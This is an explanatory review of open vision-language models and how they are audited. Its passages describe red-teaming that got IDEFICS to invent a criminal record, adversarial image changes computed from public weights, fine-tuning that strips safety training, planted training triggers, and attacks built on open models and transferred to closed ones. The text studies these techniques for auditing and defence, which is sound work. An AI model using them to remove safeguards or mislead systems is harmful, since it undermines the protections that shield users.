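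This evidence has gaps. The seven benchmarks contain no scanned documents or charts, where upper layers might help with small details. Some of the team's general results for the full 90B model also look wrong. They give it 0.0 on POPE, a test of whether objects are present in an image, without explanation, and 25.7 on ChartQA, where Meta reported 85.5 with step-by-step reasoning. Neither benchmark is part of the layer experiment, but both scores suggest that the test software did not always suit this model. The experiment also covered only a finished model, which can do without its upper cross-attention layers. A model trained without them might turn out better or worse.

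### How many visual features the model needs

Where Palacios and colleagues removed layers, Lee and colleagues removed visual features, keeping only those that the heads of the first cross-attention layer had picked. To rank the image features, they added up the attention weights $\alpha$ that each feature $i$ receives in head $h$ from all the words $j$ of the prompt:

$$p_i^h = \sum_{j} \alpha_{i}^{j,h}$$

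Each head selects the fraction $K$ of features with the highest totals. Because the heads select different features, a $K$ of 20% kept 52% of the features on SEED-Bench. The rule works because almost every word attended to the same few features, and these stayed the same from one cross-attention layer to the next.

Like the 11B model, the 90B model did nearly as well with about half of its features, scoring 75.4 on SEED-Bench with 51% of them and 76.3 with all of them. The table shows how far the team could reduce the number of features in the 11B model. MMVP consists of pairs of images that look different to people but similar to CLIP.

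| Setting of $K$ | Features left on SEED-Bench | SEED-Bench | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 100% | 72.6 | 46.7 |
| 0.20 | 52% | 72.1 | 47.3 |
| 0.15 | 41% | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| 0.10 | 28% | 69.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 62.3 | 33.0 |

Below about 40% of the features, MMVP suffered first, presumably because its questions turn on details that CLIP tends to miss.

In two control tests, keeping a random half of the features lowered the SEED-Bench score to 67.0, while keeping every second feature gave 71.8, no worse than the attention-based rule when it kept a similar number. So on these questions, much of the redundancy comes from neighbouring image patches containing similar information. The attention-based rule did better on open-ended descriptions and on MME, a broader set of yes/no questions, where it scored 1,669 points against 1,628 for keeping every second feature.

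### Where chart reading goes wrong

A vision-language model can answer a question about a chart wrongly because the vision encoder missed a data point, the language model miscalculated, or information was lost between them. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test to distinguish these causes. The test has 768 computer-drawn scatter plots and 3,968 questions. Each plot has 1 to 16 points, drawn as coloured shapes at whole-number positions on a small grid. The questions ask for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the highest or lowest point, and the mean.

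Llama 3.2 Vision 11B answered 55.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.7% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B and 69.3% for InternVL3 14B, both of which are token-insertion models. All three always counted correctly when there was one point and never when there were 16.

To find out what the vision encoder had captured, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from one layer's vectors. Here, the fact was the coordinates of a given object, such as the red square. They trained the probes on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400 others with combinations of coordinates that had not occurred in training. The probes identified the position with 100% accuracy in all three vision encoders. In Llama's language model, their accuracy jumped after the first cross-attention layer and kept rising, but it never reached 100%.

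Llama often answered by first listing the coordinates of the points and then doing the arithmetic. When the team asked for such lists directly, 91% of the coordinates were right for the simplest plots but only 20% for crowded ones. When the team wrote the correct coordinates into the start of Llama's reasoning, its accuracy rose substantially on most tasks. This suggests that the arithmetic was mostly sound and that the errors came from extracting the positions from the image features.

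Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the hand-off from the vision encoder to the language model. The probes alone can't prove this, because a probe may use information in a form that the model cannot use. They acknowledge this limit, and the experiment with the correct coordinates is stronger evidence.

Their further suggestion that these models face fundamental architectural constraints is harder to accept. InternVL3, which has an ordinary token-insertion design, listed coordinates almost perfectly even for crowded plots. LLaVA-OneVision has the same kind of design but did badly, and probe accuracy dropped sharply inside its language model. The problem therefore appears in both designs, and at least one model avoids it. Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples also raised Llama from 54.2% to 77.7% on a mixture of these and harder tasks. Such limited fine-tuning can't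 settle whether more data would be enough, though the team takes the remaining errors as a sign that it would not.

Correct coordinates did not help on every task. When the team asked about overall patterns in plots with 16 to 128 points, such as whether two quantities are strongly correlated or which point is the outlier, the lists of coordinates lowered the scores of all three models. A long list of numbers may be a poor substitute for seeing a pattern at a glance, as a person does.

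### Résumés, dating profiles and arrest reports

Hugging Face, which built IDEFICS, reports in the model card that it red-teamed the model, meaning that testers tried to provoke false or harmful output. When shown a picture of Donald Trump and asked who the 46th president of the United States was, the model answered Trump instead of Joe Biden. It usually refused to rank people by trustworthiness from their photographs, but with enough attempts testers got it to write two paragraphs about a stranger's "criminal history", with invented charges of assault and drug possession. It also diagnosed a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray when asked for medical problems. The card gives no counts, so these cases don't show how often such output occurs.

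Hugging Face also ran a more systematic comparison on the instruction-tuned models. Each prompt contained one portrait, asked the model to describe the person's appearance, and then asked for one of three texts:

- a résumé with degrees and recent jobs
- two paragraphs of a dating profile in the first person
- the headline and first paragraph of an article about the person's recent arrest

The portraits came from two collections, FairFace and Stable Bias. FairFace has 108,501 photographs from Flickr with labels for gender, age and seven racial groups. Stable Bias consists of portraits that an image generator made from the prompt "A photo portrait of a (ethnicity) (gender) at work", with different words in the brackets. It includes non-binary people, for whom FairFace has no label.

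To compare the texts, the team used TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting words. In its basic form, the weight of a term $t$ in a text $d$ is

$$w(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is how often the term occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of texts that contain the term. A word like "arrested", which would occur in nearly every arrest report, gets a weight near zero. If "theft" occurred in one report out of five, each occurrence would add 1.6 to its weight. The team averaged each term's weights over all texts for a group and sorted the terms by how much these averages varied between groups.

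In the arrest reports for FairFace, the model associated "theft" more often with East Asian, Indian, Black and Southeast Asian people than with White and Middle Eastern people. In the résumés, "financial", "development", "product" and "software" appeared more often for men. For the synthetic portraits, "data" and "science" appeared more often for non-binary people. A toxicity classifier flagged very few of the texts, and those it flagged were mostly harmless, such as a description of a T-shirt with a swear word.

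The toxicity result is reassuring only about insults. The classifier can't detect stereotypes expressed without toxic words, as in an article with an invented theft or a résumé with a software job chosen because the subject is a man.

The word comparison has weaknesses too. The card omits the size of the differences and whether they exceed chance. Sorting thousands of terms by variance puts the largest differences on top even if all of them are accidental. Repeating the comparison on a second random half of the portraits would show which differences recur. The method also doesn't identify the source of a difference. People in the two collections may differ in clothing, age or surroundings as well as in race and gender, and the request to describe the person's appearance gives such details extra weight. The language model could also supply the stereotype once the description names an ethnic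 group. Running the same prompts with a written description in place of the portrait would separate the language model's contribution from the picture's.

Hugging Face's model card reports how accurately the models sorted FairFace portraits in three classification tasks, and how much the accuracy varied across combinations of race and gender. In the most uneven task, instruction tuning barely changed the 80B model's accuracy, which went from 64.1% to 63.4%, but it raised the standard deviation between groups from 16.1 to 25.6 points. In the 9B model, the standard deviation rose from 13.0 to 22.2 points.

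Hugging Face published all the generated texts and the notebook with the analysis, so others can repeat the comparison with better statistics.

### Hallucination and what examples do to it

*Beyond Task Performance* (Shukor et al., 2023) tested ten open models with 3 to 80 billion parameters, including OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS. It examined object hallucination (mentioning something the picture does not contain) and four abilities: declining to answer unanswerable questions, matching images with sentences that differ in small ways, explaining an answer, and following instructions. It also tested whether worked examples in the prompt fix the models' flaws in these areas.

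Examples made the models better at explaining their answers and at declining to answer. They helped only slightly with following instructions and not at all with the sentence matching, and they increased hallucination. Two members of that team, Shukor and Matthieu Cord, also worked on the 2024 study of IDEFICS by Baldassini and colleagues, which cites this increase in hallucination as a known flaw of few-shot prompting.

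Their own findings suggest how few-shot prompts could lead to more invented objects. When text and pictures do not match, IDEFICS tends to use the most common phrases in its examples, and it sometimes copies the last example outright. Both behaviours put objects from other pictures into captions. OpenFlamingo described a white dog as yellow for a similar reason. CIDEr can hide the problem, because conventional phrases in the right style raise a caption's score more than one invented object lowers it. A few-shot prompt can therefore raise both the CIDEr score and the number of invented objects in COCO captions.

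### Small image changes and a hardened encoder

Image networks are known to be vulnerable to deliberate pixel changes that are too small for people to notice but greatly change the network's features. In a vision-language model, the language model receives the picture only as these features, so it may describe something that isn't there or give a false answer as fluently as usual.

Reusing frozen encoders spreads the weakness. OpenFlamingo and the first LLaVA models all used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 encoders with their weights unchanged, so an image that misleads one of these encoders can affect every model that contains it, whatever language model follows. The encoder's weights are also public, so anyone can look for its weak points without access to the finished system.

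Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used the same fact for a defence. They started from a copy of the CLIP encoder and trained it further so that small changes to an image would hardly change its output. If $f_0$ is the original encoder, $f$ the copy in training and $\delta$ a change that alters no pixel value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, the loss for an image $x$ is

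$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\lVert f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Training with this formula makes the copy's features for a picture, even after the worst permitted change, nearly the same as those the original encoder gives for the unaltered picture. The training needs no captions or labels, because the original encoder supplies the targets.

OpenFlamingo's Resampler and gated blocks were trained on the original CLIP features. A hardened encoder trained to keep its features close to those can replace the original, and the rest of the model needs no retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped their encoder into both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA and made both much more resistant to altered images. An encoder hardened only to keep classifying ImageNet photographs correctly would not be trained to preserve the other features that a captioning model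 depends on.

The defence tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, because features that resist small changes also respond less to real fine detail. The loss grows with the size of the changes that the encoder must withstand. The training covers only changes up to the size $\varepsilon$, and it does not protect against a visibly edited picture or a misleading sentence written in the image, since the encoder is supposed to pass both on.

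The swap also works only in models that kept the original encoder unchanged. Meta kept training the encoder of Llama 3.2 Vision together with the cross-attention layers, and Hugging Face unfroze the encoder for the instruction-tuned IDEFICS. Both encoders now produce different features from the public originals, so a hardened copy of the original would no longer work. Each model would need a hardened version of its own encoder, which anyone with the weights can train.

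## 2023 to 2026: what each kind of release lets an auditor check

Outside researchers could harden OpenFlamingo's vision encoder and switch off layers in Llama 3.2 Vision because the weights of both models had been published. Nobody outside DeepMind could do either with Flamingo. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria set in advance. The auditor can be a regulator, a hired firm, a journalist or an academic, and what the developer releases largely determines which criteria they can test.

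### Five releases compared

The table also includes one model outside Flamingo's line, Molmo, a token-insertion model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. The institute published the model's data and training code as well as its weights.

| | Flamingo | OpenFlamingo | IDEFICS | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data for training the vision-language model | private | public datasets | public datasets | private | public datasets |
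| Data for training the vision encoder | private | private (CLIP) | public (LAION-2B) | private | private (CLIP) |
| Training code | pseudo-code | yes | only the code that built OBELICS | no | yes |
| Account of the training run | paper | report with loss curves | paper, working notes and logbook | report on earlier versions | paper |
| Licence | none | looser than LLaMA's | research only, because of LLaMA | Meta's own, with limits in the EU | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |

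OpenFlamingo's Resampler and gated blocks were trained on public data, but they receive every image through CLIP, whose training data OpenAI kept private. If OpenFlamingo misjudges a group of people, an auditor can search Multimodal C4 and LAION-2B for the cause, but not CLIP's training data. Molmo has the same gap. Two of the four Molmo models, including the largest, also contain Alibaba's Qwen2 language model, whose training data is private too.

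Public data can also become unavailable. LAION withdrew LAION-2B four months after the OpenFlamingo report came out, and the cleaned version is a different dataset. Even with an old copy, an auditor would need a record of the draws to tell exactly what the model trained on, because Gao and colleagues used only part of the English pairs and drew the files at random with replacement.

### What each item can answer

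| Item | A question it answers | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which parts of the model does a behaviour depend on? | Without its outer cross-attention layers, Llama 3.2 Vision kept its average score |
| List of training data | Did the model train on material from its tests? | IDEFICS trained on COCO captions |
| Training data itself | Does it contain illegal or private material? | Thiel found links to abuse images in LAION-5B |
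| Training code | Does a result survive when one part changes? | Others can repeat OpenFlamingo's training with a different language model |
| Logs and notes | What went wrong, and what did the developers try? | Sanh counted 11 rollbacks for IDEFICS-80B, the paper three restarts |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When did a behaviour appear, and did the choice of stopping point flatter the scores? | Hugging Face chose the IDEFICS checkpoints by their benchmark scores |

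The COCO case required no access to files because Hugging Face had listed the collections of research captions in the training mixture. The list also includes Visual Genome, which took many of its photographs from COCO. VQAv2 and OK-VQA also use COCO photographs, so the list bears on them too. One entry records that a server failure kept the SBU Captions collection out of the mixture, which an outsider could hardly have learned any other way. But a list's accuracy depends on the developer's record-keeping and honesty, and checking it requires the data.

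Auditors of these models most need the unreleased training checkpoints. With the IDEFICS checkpoints from before and after the chosen ones, anyone could measure how much Hugging Face raised the results by selecting checkpoints on benchmark scores. The research group EleutherAI has shown that such a release is feasible for text models by publishing 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, from the first steps of training to the last.

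### Is asking questions enough?

Most developers of closed systems have let outsiders only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little, and distinguish five levels of access. The right-hand column applies each level to a Flamingo-type model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would allow |
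|---|---|---|
| Black-box | inputs and outputs | black out the images and compare the answers |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as word probabilities | measure how far an image raises the probability of the right answer |
| De facto white-box | any procedure, but no copy of the weights | train probes on the developer's own computers |
| White-box | weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | remove layers, or compute an image that misleads the model |
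| Outside-the-box | data, code, documentation, internal test results | look for benchmark images in the training data |

Their first argument is about coverage. The possible inputs are far too many to try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose that a model fails on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one failure is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

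which is 9.5% for 1,000 prompts and reaches 95% only at about 30,000. If the failure needs a particular trigger, such as a phrase that somebody planted in the training data, random prompts will practically never find it.

Gradients make the search much faster, especially for images. To find a small change that misleads a model, an auditor with the weights can compute how the model's error depends on every pixel value in a single backward pass. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 such values, so an auditor limited to queries would need about 150,000 queries to get the same information by changing one value at a time. Other methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as inefficient ways to estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights could compute directly. Text is harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by a small amount. White-box auditors can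 therefore search for such failures more easily in a model that accepts images than in a text-only model.

Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Queries can show only that it did not do so in the cases tested. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, since the model's answers could not depend on a difference it does not represent. But the failure of a simple probe would not establish this, because the probe may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

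Auditors can fine-tune a model to test for abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove. Documentation helps them aim their tests, and training data lets them trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues cite Thiel's discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B as an example.

Later that year, Cen and Alur argued that the same training data or training recipe can yield models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the settings and the random starting weights. Only tests of the finished model therefore yield evidence about the system that people will use. They concluded that auditors need at least query access, but often don't need access to the whole training process. Queries cost less and expose fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can run the same test on many systems, even after a developer changes the architecture.

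They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, and the arrest reports that IDEFICS wrote about portraits show how well that can work. Suppose that the word "theft" turns up in 5% of the reports for one group and 8% for another. To detect that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.05\times0.95+0.08\times0.92\big]}{(0.08-0.05)^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

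reports per group. FairFace has about 15,500 portraits per group on average, so query access is ample for this question, although a search through thousands of words needs a stricter threshold. For Cen and Alur the assumption that the test starts from corresponds to a legal presumption, and it decides who bears the burden of proof. Under a presumption of equal treatment, the auditor has to show the difference.

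The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or practices. In their example, Facebook's ranking system once gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", and they think an audit of the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider before the change amplified emotional posts. Casper and colleagues accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive. It remains open what access a regulator should demand by default, but the studies of open vision-language models favour the higher level of access. Queries were enough to show that IDEFICS answers many questions without using the example images, but Palacios and colleagues needed the weights to locate the layers through which Llama 3.2 Vision takes in a picture's content.

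Companies also object that deep access leads to leaks. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 experts who visit nuclear facilities. Auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices, or send their procedures to its servers, without receiving the weights.

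### Auditing Flamingo through its copies

DeepMind kept Flamingo closed, but some conclusions from studying OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS also apply to it because they follow from the published design, not the weights. In all three models, the only image a word can attend to directly is the latest one before it. All three compress each image to 64 visual tokens, even if it is a page of small print. The base version of each answers a prompt without images as its underlying language model would. An auditor can state these facts about Flamingo without running it, if DeepMind's paper describes the model correctly.

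An auditor cannot assume that a replication behaves like Flamingo, because the vision encoder, language model and training data all differ. Cen and Alur's point that one recipe can produce many models applies even more strongly when the components and data change too. Removing the example images lowered IDEFICS-9B's COCO score by many points and OpenFlamingo-9B's by few, so the two replications cannot both be a good guide to Flamingo. On Hateful Memes, worked examples lowered IDEFICS-80B's score and raised Flamingo-80B's, so an auditor who relied on IDEFICS-80B would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

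A result found in both open replications is better evidence about Flamingo than a result found in one, but both use a CLIP-type encoder and image-text pairs from LAION, so a fault they share may come from these substitutes. The finding that example images add little in question answering is better supported, because Chen and colleagues also saw it in Qwen-VL, which has a different design. It is reasonable to expect the same of Flamingo, and DeepMind could check by rerunning its question-answering tests with the example images blacked out.

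Some things do not transfer at all:

- what M3W and DeepMind's other datasets contain, including any abuse images or personal details
- which texts or pictures Flamingo memorised
- how often it invents objects, and how its descriptions differ between groups of people
- bugs in a copy, such as the untrained marker tokens in OpenFlamingo-4B

An open replication is most useful for preparing tests of the original. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. They also describe a scheme in which auditors develop tests on a mock version of a model, to which they have full access, and the developer then runs those tests on the real one. OpenFlamingo could serve as the mock version for Flamingo. Image attacks would probably transfer poorly, since DeepMind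 trained its own image encoder with a different architecture, but nobody can check this without at least query access to Flamingo. Cen and Alur likewise list related open-source models only as a supplement to queries.

### The three licences inside IDEFICS

A licence determines who may carry out an audit. In IDEFICS-80B, the vision encoder and the layers that Hugging Face trained are under MIT licences, which allow almost any use. The rest, about four fifths of the parameters, is LLaMA under Meta's research-only licence. Hugging Face could put its own layers under the MIT licence because their weights don't derive from LLaMA's, but it had no right to loosen Meta's terms.

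In practice, the strictest licence governs the whole model. A university group can study IDEFICS freely, but a firm paid to audit it would first have to determine whether paid work counts as non-commercial research. For the instruction-tuned version, Hugging Face unfroze every part of the model, altering LLaMA's 65 billion parameters, so the MIT licence for "additional weights" no longer matches a distinct set of layers.

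### The case against release

The strongest objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back, whereas a company that finds a serious fault in a product it runs on its own servers can switch it off. Awadalla and Gao retired the first OpenFlamingo after three months, but other groups had already built two assistants on it. Thiel wanted companies to withdraw image generators trained on the old LAION data, but developers of open models can only ask people to stop using them.

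Users can also remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a large language model's safety training. IDEFICS-instruct usually declined offensive requests, but Hugging Face's notebook for fine-tuning the 9B model on one GPU would work equally well for training it to stop refusing. Published weights also give attackers the gradients that auditors use to find images that mislead the model.

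Distributing a dataset can itself cause harm. LAION-5B gave thousands of people links to images of abused children. An open dataset also spreads private photographs to people the owners never meant to share them with.

These drawbacks are real, but their weight depends on what a release adds to what people can already do. Keeping a model closed does not rule out tampering. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning services among the ways suppressed abilities can resurface, and OpenAI offered one for GPT-3.5. OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS added little, because an invented criminal record comes from the language model and LLaMA's weights were already in circulation. The argument against releasing weights gets stronger as models become more capable, so the benign experience with Flamingo's replications is poor evidence about releasing a frontier model in 2026.

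The objection to open data is harder to answer with a general rule, because publication both spread the LAION links and made it possible to find them. Re-LAION-5B is a compromise that offers cleaned data to researchers who state their affiliation. They can still do the kind of check that Thiel made, but casual downloaders can't get the data.

### What counts as "open"

Hugging Face chose the term "open-access" for IDEFICS carefully, because "open source" has a definition. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. Under the AI definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the data cannot be shared, a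 description is enough.

That last provision caused the dispute. Critics, among them the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model without its data. The Initiative replied that the law forbids sharing some data, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a small niche. LAION's history supports the critics on one point. LAION-5B could have been accurately described as pairs of images and alt text from Common Crawl, filtered with CLIP and a classifier for unsafe images, but no one could have compared that description with a list of known abuse images.

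IDEFICS does not meet this definition because of LLaMA's licence, and Llama 3.2 Vision does not meet it because of both its licence and its data. OpenFlamingo and Molmo come much closer, but OpenAI's published account of CLIP's data probably would not let anyone build an equivalent encoder.

The EU's 2024 AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts providers that publish the weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Exempt providers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content, which is meant to list the main data collections and describe the rest in general terms. For a model like IDEFICS, the summary would probably have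 named OBELICS and LAION. It could easily have omitted COCO's name, because COCO supplied little more than a hundred thousand captioned images out of nearly 1.6 billion training images, although it mattered more than any other dataset for interpreting the scores.

Voluntary disclosure has meanwhile declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades large developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers revised the indicators between those editions, so stricter criteria may explain part of the drop.

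### Assessors inside the company

In 2026 two developers of closed models let selected outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but considers some of the relevant information too sensitive to publish. The six METR staff have company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in preset categories, such as details of model architecture. The company was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about a role as evaluator.

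Such assessors can examine things that released weights don't reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally before release, and dangers that depend on the company's own monitoring. Tests of published weights miss these dangers just as tests of a closed model do, since Meta's download of Llama 3.2 Vision also contains only finished models.

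OpenAI's version gives outsiders less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including the raw text of their reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. It decides on each request for more access, may ask for redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

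Transluce says that this is not comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same comparison. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but called the pilot a retreat from that pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for what such assessors may see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them.

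The first large report shows the main weakness of the arrangement. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had spent over eleven weeks at the company and conducted about fifteen interviews, and that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

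Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of it. When Thiel and LAION disagreed about the number of abuse images, both could check the same dataset against lists of hashes, and the dispute produced a second count. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's work in this way. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for Anthropic because the material could speed up other developers, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title that a reason not to publish the report doesn't justify refusing to show it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
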